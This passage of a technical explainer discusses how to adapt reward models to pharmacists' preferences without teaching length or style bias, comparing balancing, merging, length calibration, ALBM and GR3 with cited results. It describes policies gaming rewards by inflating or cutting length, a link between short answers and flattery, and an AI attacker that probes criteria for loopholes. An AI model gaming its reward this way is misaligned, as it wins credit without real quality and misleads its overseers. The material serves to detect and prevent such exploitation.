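Repeating the test with 4 and 64 answers per prompt also helps. If the relationship between the two models holds throughout, the general score should rise in the ratio 1.03 to 1.77 to 2.34 for 4, 16 and 64 answers. If it rises up to 16 answers and falls at 64, the adapted model is giving its very highest scores to answers that the general model scores lower. Stronger optimisation would then produce more of these answers.

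The other measurements show what the picks gain or lose besides quality. These features can be linked in unexpected ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. Favouring short answers could therefore make a policy more flattering, although the length-penalty experiment found no clear sign of this.

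Specialists are not a perfect standard either. The paper cites a mental-health study in which three psychiatrists rated identical answers using the same criteria. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and part of the disagreement came from incompatible clinical approaches, according to interviews. The team should have several pharmacists judge each pair and report how often they agree. With 200 pairs per policy, a 60% preference for the picks would have a margin of error of about 7 points, before accounting for disagreement among the pharmacists.

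Best-of-N sampling puts only mild optimization pressure on the reward model. Choosing the best of 16 answers shifts the policy's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 nats, and it can only select answers that the policy already writes. The choice also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so the test would miss problems that appear only when compressed scores are combined with a fixed KL penalty. A short reinforcement learning run could reveal those problems.

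### When is agreement weak evidence?

Two reward models can agree because they both score good answers highly or because they make the same mistakes. Suppose each model's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and that quality and each model's error have a standard deviation of 1 across a policy's answers. The adapted model picks the answer it scores highest out of 16.

| Average rise, in points | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.8 |
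|---|---|---|
| Adapted score | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| True quality | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| General score | 1.25 | 2.25 |

The general score rises exactly as much as true quality if the general model's errors are independent of the adapted model's, but almost twice as much if the two models share errors, which makes the adapted model look better than it is. If the 16 answers were all equally good, the general score would not rise with independent errors but would rise by 1.41 points with shared errors.

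An adapted model probably shares many errors with the general model it started from. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed more when they shared pretraining. Models with separate starting points could also share errors if they were trained on the same data. If two developers use the same preference pairs, both models may learn the annotators' taste for length or the style of the language models that wrote the answers.

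The team could therefore add a second general model with a different base model and, as far as it can tell, different preference data. If the original general model's score rises while the second model's score stays flat, shared errors are a likely cause, and the pharmacists should read those answers first.

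## How can a reward model be adapted without teaching it length or style?

The best starting point is probably a set of preference pairs in which length and style don't predict which response is preferred. Anyone correcting for length later has to guess how much of the specialists' preference for it was genuine. A team can also keep the adapted model close to the general one, remove the effect of length from its scores, or limit length while training the policy. Each approach has helped in at least one experiment, but none of these experiments tested whether it stops a general reward model from learning to favor length from a few thousand specialist pairs. Two of the studies below adapted general reward models, but neither measured length bias. The others trained or corrected general reward models, so applying their results to adaptation is an inference.

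### Pairs in which length does not predict the winner

The pharmacists chose the longer answer in about 700 of their 1,000 pairs. The simplest remedy is to discard 400 of those, so that the longer answer wins in half of the remaining 600. Weighting the pairs wastes less data. If each of the 300 pairs won by the shorter answer counts 2.33 times in the loss, the two groups have equal influence, and the data carry about as much information as 840 equally weighted pairs. However, weighting also magnifies the effect of any labelling mistakes among those 300. With either method, the team should match the size of the length difference as well as its direction, as Fein and colleagues did with the Reddit stories.

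Balancing also removes any preference for length that the specialists really have. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on WebGPT with and without balancing. Balancing lowered the error rate from 64% to 37% where people had chosen the shorter answer, but raised it from 19% to 44% where they had chosen the longer one.

The higher error rate on pairs that the longer answer won is expected, because any method that stops a reward model from relying on length will raise it. But overall accuracy also fell, from 62% to 59%, which suggests that balancing removed some useful information.

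The team could avoid discarding pairs by collecting better ones. For each question, it could sample eight answers from one language model, using the same instructions, and show the pharmacists two that are close in length but differ in content. The extra samples take computing time, which is cheaper than pharmacists' time. Because both answers come from the same source, authorship can't predict the label either.

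The closest evidence for this approach is the medical-image study by Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues, in which pairs with matched styles led to higher accuracy than mismatched pairs. It used DPO, so there was no separate reward model to test.

Matched pairs have two drawbacks. In a linear reward model, two answers of equal length produce no gradient for the length weight, so the adapted model keeps the general model's length preference. If the pharmacists want longer answers for patient leaflets, the team needs some pairs that present the same facts at two lengths. The model may also learn slowly from the most informative pairs, because the Bradley-Terry loss tends to produce small updates when two answers are nearly alike.

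### Staying close to the general model

Cheng and colleagues provide direct evidence that a general reward model is a better starting point than a plain language model. Fine-tuning LLaMA straight on their role-play data gave an average accuracy of 77.9% across the four fields. Training it first on about 91,000 general preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness raised this to 83.1%.

One way they tried to preserve the model's general ability during the domain stage was to add more general pairs to the stage before it. The resulting model lost less accuracy on the original general pairs during adaptation, but its average accuracy in the four fields was about one point lower, at 82.2%.

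The other was to add a language-modelling loss during the domain stage, so that the network also learned to predict the text of the chosen answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, the model kept more of its general accuracy, and its average accuracy in the four fields hardly changed, at 82.9%. With $\mu = 1$, its accuracy on the domain pairs fell noticeably more. The extra loss term needs no new data, but it might make the network more sensitive to the style of the chosen answers, since it trains the network to imitate them. Cheng and colleagues did not test for that, and the answers in their four fields were too similar in length to teach a preference for length.

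They also did not try mixing general pairs into the domain stage, which might reduce the compression Puri and Prakash found. If half the pairs in each batch compared sound advice with harmful advice, narrowing the gap between their scores would raise the loss. This is an inference from how the loss works.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) extends the language-modelling idea by keeping the original layer that predicts the next word and training it alongside the score head. Both take the same final-layer activations as input. The simplest version, which predicts the chosen answers, worked best with limited data. The table shows accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter model on pairs from the training collection and on two outside test sets.

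| | Training collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 pairs, ordinary loss | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 pairs, with text prediction | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 pairs, ordinary loss | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 pairs, with text prediction | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The gains were larger with 40,000 pairs than with 400,000, which is encouraging for small data sets, but 40,000 is 40 times what the pharmacists' team has. The experiment also started from a language model rather than a general reward model. Yang and colleagues argue that a new, randomly initialised score head distorts the features learned in pretraining. A general reward model already has a trained head, so there may be less damage for the method to prevent.

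Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, restrain the scores themselves. They add a penalty on the square of the average score in each batch of training pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\bar{r}^{\,2}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average over all chosen and rejected answers in the batch. The penalty limits extreme scores, which Hong and colleagues trace to the growing spread in the lengths of the final-layer activation vectors during ordinary training. It contains no term for answer length. Even so, a policy trained against an 8-billion-parameter reward model with this penalty wrote answers that were 40% shorter on AlpacaEval, and its win rate rose by 7%. The reward model had learned from about 80,000 general pairs.

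This penalty is weaker than the one Puri and Prakash used, which acts on each pair separately. If a batch has two pairs, one with scores of 30 and 28 and the other with scores of −28 and −30, the batch average is zero, so Hong and colleagues' penalty is zero. The pairwise penalty is $0.01 \times 58^2$, or about 34, for each pair.

Narrow data could remove that advantage. If every answer in the batch is sound medical advice that scores near 30, the batch average is near 30, and the penalty pushes all the scores down. The team could prevent this by first subtracting the general model's average score on the domain's answers from every score, which doesn't change which answers are preferred. A short adaptation run may not have the problem that the penalty was designed to fix, because the lengths of the activation vectors hardly changed in RM-Llama.

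A more direct safeguard would be a floor on margins, a version of the margin-preserving penalty that Puri and Prakash suggest but have not tested. The team would record the general model's margins on a set of trusted pairs and add a penalty whenever the adapted model's margin on a pair fell below, say, 80% of the original. An original margin of 37 would have a floor of about 30, so a fall to 3 would incur a large penalty. The trusted pairs should have answers of similar length, or the floor would preserve the general model's length bias along with its ability to tell better answers from worse ones.

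### Adding domain knowledge without preference training

Another way to adapt a reward model is to average its weights with those of a language model that already knows the field. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, did this for mathematics and programming. Both models have to come from the same pretrained model, so that their weights correspond. The merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{domain}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward}}$$

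and the score head comes unchanged from the reward model. At $\lambda = 0.35$, a weight of 0.30 in the domain model and 0.10 in the reward model becomes 0.17.

Lin and colleagues needed a small set of domain pairs to choose $\lambda$, so they asked whether fine-tuning the reward model on those pairs would work better. The table compares the options for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model. MetaMath and MAmmoTH are language models trained for mathematics. The last column shows how often the reward model's top choice among 16 answers solved a grade-school problem.

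| | RewardBench mathematics | RewardBench code | RewardBench difficult chat | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 68.2% | 78.9% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the small mathematics set | 68.7% | 79.1% | 48.5% | 35.2% |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6% | 85.7% | 44.5% | 40.7% |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2% | 84.1% | 44.7% | 40.5% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the training pairs from 84% to 90% but hardly changed results elsewhere. Merging raised mathematics scores by 11 to 17 points but lowered difficult chat scores by about three. The small set was therefore more useful for choosing one number in the merge than for changing the model's weights.

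Merging should also limit the damage from confounded pairs, because a single merging weight leaves much less room to learn length than fine-tuning does. However, it adds knowledge of the field, not the specialists' preferences. Merging in a pharmacology language model might help the reward model recognise a wrong dose, but not how much explanation a pharmacist wants.

Lin and colleagues tested only mathematics and code. They did not measure length bias, train a policy, or examine how the domain model's writing style could affect the scores. The same arithmetic could average an adapted reward model with the general one it came from. With LoRA, this only requires multiplying the learned correction by a number such as 0.5. That would weaken what the model learned about length, but also about drug interactions.

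### Subtracting length from the score

If the reward model has already learned to favour length, the team can correct its scores. The curve-fitting method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* subtracts the value of the fitted curve $f$ at each answer's length:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - f(\text{length})$$

The method estimates the curve at a given length by fitting a line through the nearby points, giving more weight to closer ones and less to outliers. Subtracting the curve from an answer's score gives how much better or worse it scored than others of about the same length.

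Suppose the adapted model scores three answers about warfarin. On average, its scores rise steeply between 150 and 250 words, then more slowly.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Original score | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Average score at that length | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Score after subtracting the curve | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Score after subtracting half the curve | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
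| Score after subtracting 0.005 per word | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Answer C has the highest original score, but A ranks first after the full correction because it scores much higher than a typical 150-word answer. A linear penalty also puts A first, but it ranks C below B because the penalty keeps growing past the length where extra words barely raise the model's score. Subtracting half the curve puts C first again. The ranking therefore depends on how much of the curve reflects bias, which we can't determine from the scores alone.

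The full correction assumes that average quality is the same at every length. If longer answers to the pharmacists' questions are better on average, the correction removes part of that advantage too. The paper offers a setting that subtracts only part of the curve, and the team could choose its value using pairs of answers that give the same facts at two lengths.

Across 33 general reward models, subtracting the curve raised the average RewardBench score by 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character. A few hundred answers are enough to fit the curve, with no new labels or training. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

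The researchers also used the corrected scores to train policies. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a general reward model scored five answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became a pair for DPO.

| | Before DPO | Original scores | Fixed penalty | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, length-adjusted win rate | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, answer length in characters | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
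| Gemma 2 9B, length-adjusted win rate | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, answer length in characters | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |

The fixed penalty did almost as well as the curve, but it is harder to transfer to another reward model because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. For one of the reward models tested, the penalty did not measurably change how easily a change in verbosity could shift the results. If adaptation shrinks the scores twelvefold, a penalty chosen for the general model becomes twelve times as strong relative to them. Refitting the curve after adaptation adjusts it to the new scale.

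The fitted curve did better here than in the previous section's best-of-N tests. A curve fitted across prompts mixes the effect of length with differences between prompts. Some prompts may get both longer answers and higher scores, even if length has no effect among answers to the same prompt. The team could remove these differences by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting. The earlier test with 200 prompts and 16 answers per prompt would supply 3,200 points. The previous section's linear projection avoids curve-fitting but needs pairs of concise and verbose answers.

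### Training the reward model against its own length curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit a curve to the reward model's length bias during training. They first train an ordinary reward model, which picks up length bias. They then train a small second network to predict the reward model's scores from answer length alone. In the final stage, they continue training the reward model on the preference pairs, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps so that the curve stays accurate as the bias changes.

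Scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. The table compares reward models trained on 30,000 general preference pairs, and policies trained with DPO on 8,000 pairs that those models relabelled.

| | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, with length curve | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, with length curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 67.3% |
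| Accuracy where the longer answer won | 80.7% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy where the shorter answer won | 56.9% | 65.7% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Policy's answer length in tokens | 254 | 174 | 267 | 189 |
| Policy's length-adjusted win rate | 58.6% | 62.2% | 57.4% | 59.5% |

The policies' answers were about 30% shorter, and their win rates against the starting model were two to four points higher. The reward models became much more accurate on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, but their overall accuracy changed little.

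Zhao and colleagues' correction may have gone too far. They treat it as a success when a model is about equally accurate on pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where the shorter one did. The longer answer won 58% of their test pairs. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect reward model would score about 87% on the first kind of pair and 70% on the second, a gap of 17 points. The ordinary models had gaps of 24 and 33 points, and the corrected ones had gaps of 8 and 3. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may not be entirely independent of length.

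The method could suit adaptation because a general reward model with length bias could replace the first stage. The final stage would then remove the old bias while the model learned from the new pairs. Nobody has tested this on 1,000 pairs, where each batch would give only a rough estimate of the correlation. The team could instead estimate the correlation on unlabelled answers, since calculating it doesn't require preference labels.

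### Restoring length where the prompt calls for it

Bu and colleagues designed their own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), to keep a preference for length where people seem to want it. The reward model has one head for quality and another for length. Training pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's correlation as high as possible. A third component reads the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

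$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Suppose a short answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0.5, while a long answer has 0.8 and 1.2. If a ward pharmacist asks for a quick reply and the weight on length is $w = 0.1$, the short answer wins by 1.05 to 0.92. If someone asks for a patient leaflet and $w = 0.8$, the long answer wins by 1.76 to 1.40.

The table compares ALBM with ordinary training, balanced data and ODIN, an earlier method that trains separate heads for length and quality and then discards the length head. Bu and colleagues trained the policies with PPO and used GPT-4o to compare the policies' answers with those of the policy trained against the ordinary reward model.

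| | Ordinary | Balanced data | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 62% | 59% | 58% | 63% |
| Accuracy where the longer answer won | 81% | 56% | 55% | 70% |
| Accuracy where the shorter answer won | 36% | 63% | 61% | 53% |
| Policy's answer length (198 before training) | 261 | 125 | 206 | 228 |
| Policy's wins and losses | – | 25% and 45% | 28% and 31% | 37% and 28% |

Balancing the data produced answers much shorter than the starting model's, and GPT-4o preferred them less often. The policy trained on balanced data did worst on prompts where people had originally chosen the longer answer, losing 56% of comparisons and winning 20%. ODIN lost 40% and won 26% on those prompts, but it won more often than it lost on the others. ALBM won more often than it lost on both kinds of prompt.

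This supports the case against removing the effect of length everywhere, with two reservations. GPT-4o may favour longer answers, and Bu and colleagues did not adjust for length. They also classified a prompt as one where length matters whenever the longer answer had won, though people may have chosen that answer for its content.

ALBM adds less than 1% to the time needed to score an answer, but it does not consistently beat ordinary training. With Llama 3 8B, its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary model, though both beat balancing and ODIN.

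All of these models were language models trained on WebGPT. With 1,000 pairs, the prompt component would have few examples of each kind of request, and might learn that one pharmacist prefers long answers rather than that leaflets need them. The team could set the weights by hand for a few types of request, using the pharmacists' choices between short and long versions of the same facts.

### Limiting length while the policy trains

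A length penalty can also be added to the policy's reward, leaving the reward model unchanged. It usually subtracts a fixed amount for every word or token. This adds almost no computation, but the policy can then increase its reward just by writing less, even when the answer gets worse. This happened on open questions in the previous section's length-penalty experiment.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a length factor instead. Their method, called GR3, compares each answer's length $\ell$ with the average length $\bar{\ell}$ of the answers in its GRPO group:

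$$\hat{R} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

A poor answer has little reward to multiply, so it gains little by being short. Using the group's average length also allows longer answers on prompts that need them. The researchers recommend the largest $\alpha$ for which an answer with the group's best reward and average length almost always scores at least as high as the group's average score. That value was 0.33 in their experiments.

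They trained policies against RM-Llama, the general reward model that Puri and Prakash later adapted. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard score | 77.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Arena-Hard answer length in tokens | 1,171 | 2,343 | 1,178 |
| AlpacaEval score | 50.2 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| AlpacaEval answer length in tokens | 778 | 1,670 | 765 |

GRPO doubled the length of the answers, while GR3 barely changed it and scored slightly higher. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9 as answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. GR3 raised the score to 44.1 with answers of 859 tokens.

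Multiplying a reward by a length factor penalizes longer answers only if the reward is positive. Suppose two answers both have a raw score of −2, one of 100 words and one of 300, in a group that averages 200 words. With $\alpha = 0.33$, their length factors are 0.86 and 0.67, so their rescaled scores are −1.72 and −1.34, and the longer answer scores higher. Li, Lou and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the score of a reference answer and converting the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma$.

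That conversion could cause problems for an adapted model with compressed scores. Suppose a good 300-word answer originally scores 2 points above the reference, and a poor 100-word answer scores 2 points below it.

| | Good answer, 300 words | Poor answer, 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Length factor | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Reward from the original scores | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Rescaled reward | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Reward after scores shrink twelvefold | 0.54 | 0.46 |
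| Rescaled reward after scores shrink twelvefold | 0.36 | 0.39 |

After compression, the poor answer wins because it is shorter. If all the scores shrink equally, multiplying them by 12 before applying $\sigma$ solves the problem. Multiplying by 12 would not restore a preference for quality that had shrunk more than the rest. This is an inference from the formula, because Li, Lou and colleagues did not use an adapted reward model.

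GRPO also weakens the claim that length matters less when rewards are low. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the length factor its full effect, whether that reward is 0.1 or 0.9. Favoring the shorter answer may be welcome when two answers are equally good, but it is a problem if the reward model fails to detect what the longer one adds.

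Neither a penalty nor GR3 controls style. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to predict which habits will spread before training begins. Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, measures how common a habit is among the starting policy's answers and how the reward treats it. The predicted change is

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of answers with the habit, $L$ is the log of its odds, and $g$ is how far its rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. The constant $k$ comes from one completed training run. If two habits have the same reward advantage but one appears in 50% of answers and the other in 10%, the log-odds of the more common one initially grow 2.8 times as fast.

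The formula correctly predicted whether unwanted behaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards. Across 318 runs, the reward gains predicted by a related formula had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Reflection used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that discouraged unnecessary markdown and rigidly templated answers. Its rewards came from programs, written criteria and language models calibrated to human judgements, so the evidence does not directly concern adapted reward models.

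A few dozen groups of scored answers are enough for these measurements, and the pharmacists' team would already have those groups from its best-of-16 test. If answers that open with reassurance score 0.4 standard deviations above the others, and the pharmacists don't prefer them, the team should correct the reward before training.

Predictions made at the start can become unreliable as the policy changes. For example, a length curve fitted to answers of 150 to 350 words gives little guidance once the policy writes 600-word answers. The team could pause training at intervals, sample new answers and refit the curve. It could also save some labelling for later, collecting 600 pairs at first and then 200 pairs of the policy's answers at each of two later stages. The new pairs would train the reward model on the kinds of answer it is now scoring, but they would need the same controls for length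 and style as the original pairs.

### When is it better not to adapt?

A team can leave the general reward model unchanged and use its specialist pairs for testing or for writing criteria. This avoids teaching the model new biases from narrow data, although it keeps its old ones. Whether adaptation is worth the risk depends partly on how much it could improve the model, which the team can estimate from how often two pharmacists agree.

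Suppose each pharmacist picks the better answer with the same probability on every pair, and their mistakes are independent. If two pharmacists agree on a share $A$ of pairs, the highest accuracy that any reward model can expect against one pharmacist's labels is

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If the pharmacists agree 75% of the time, the ceiling is 85%. The general model in the earlier example scored 70%, so adaptation could add up to 15 points. If they agree only 60% of the time, the ceiling is 72%, and adaptation could add at most two points. A larger apparent gain would probably come from chance or from a habit the pharmacists share, such as choosing longer answers.

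A team with only 300 preference pairs needs most of them to test whether the general model works in its field, which leaves few for training. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that such a small set is better used to choose between models or settings.

Written criteria are a good alternative when specialists can explain their choices. The pharmacists might agree that an answer must name the interaction, give the right dose adjustment and say when to call a doctor. A language model can check each point separately. The team can use the 1,000 pairs to test whether the pharmacists chose the answers that meet the criteria.

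Criteria can cause length inflation too, as they did in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. To address this kind of problem, Reflection's procedure for professional documents weights each criterion by its professional importance and penalizes unwanted content. Before training, an AI attacker receives the criteria and tries to earn credit without doing the job properly. One judge then checks the attacker's work against the criteria, while another checks whether it achieves its purpose. If they disagree, the criteria may need revision.

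The pharmacists' team could run a simple version of this test by asking a language model to list every known interaction for every drug mentioned. If the answer meets all the criteria but a pharmacist would never send it, the criteria need a penalty for irrelevant material. Reflection also gives these documents a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, so adding material to a document that has already passed doesn't increase its reward.

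Adaptation makes more sense when specialists reliably agree but can't fully explain why, as may happen with fiction. Even then, the team should first test the general model with the best available criteria in its prompt. If the model still falls well below the ceiling on pairs of similar length and style, the specialists' choices contain information it lacks, and the team has a reason to train on them.
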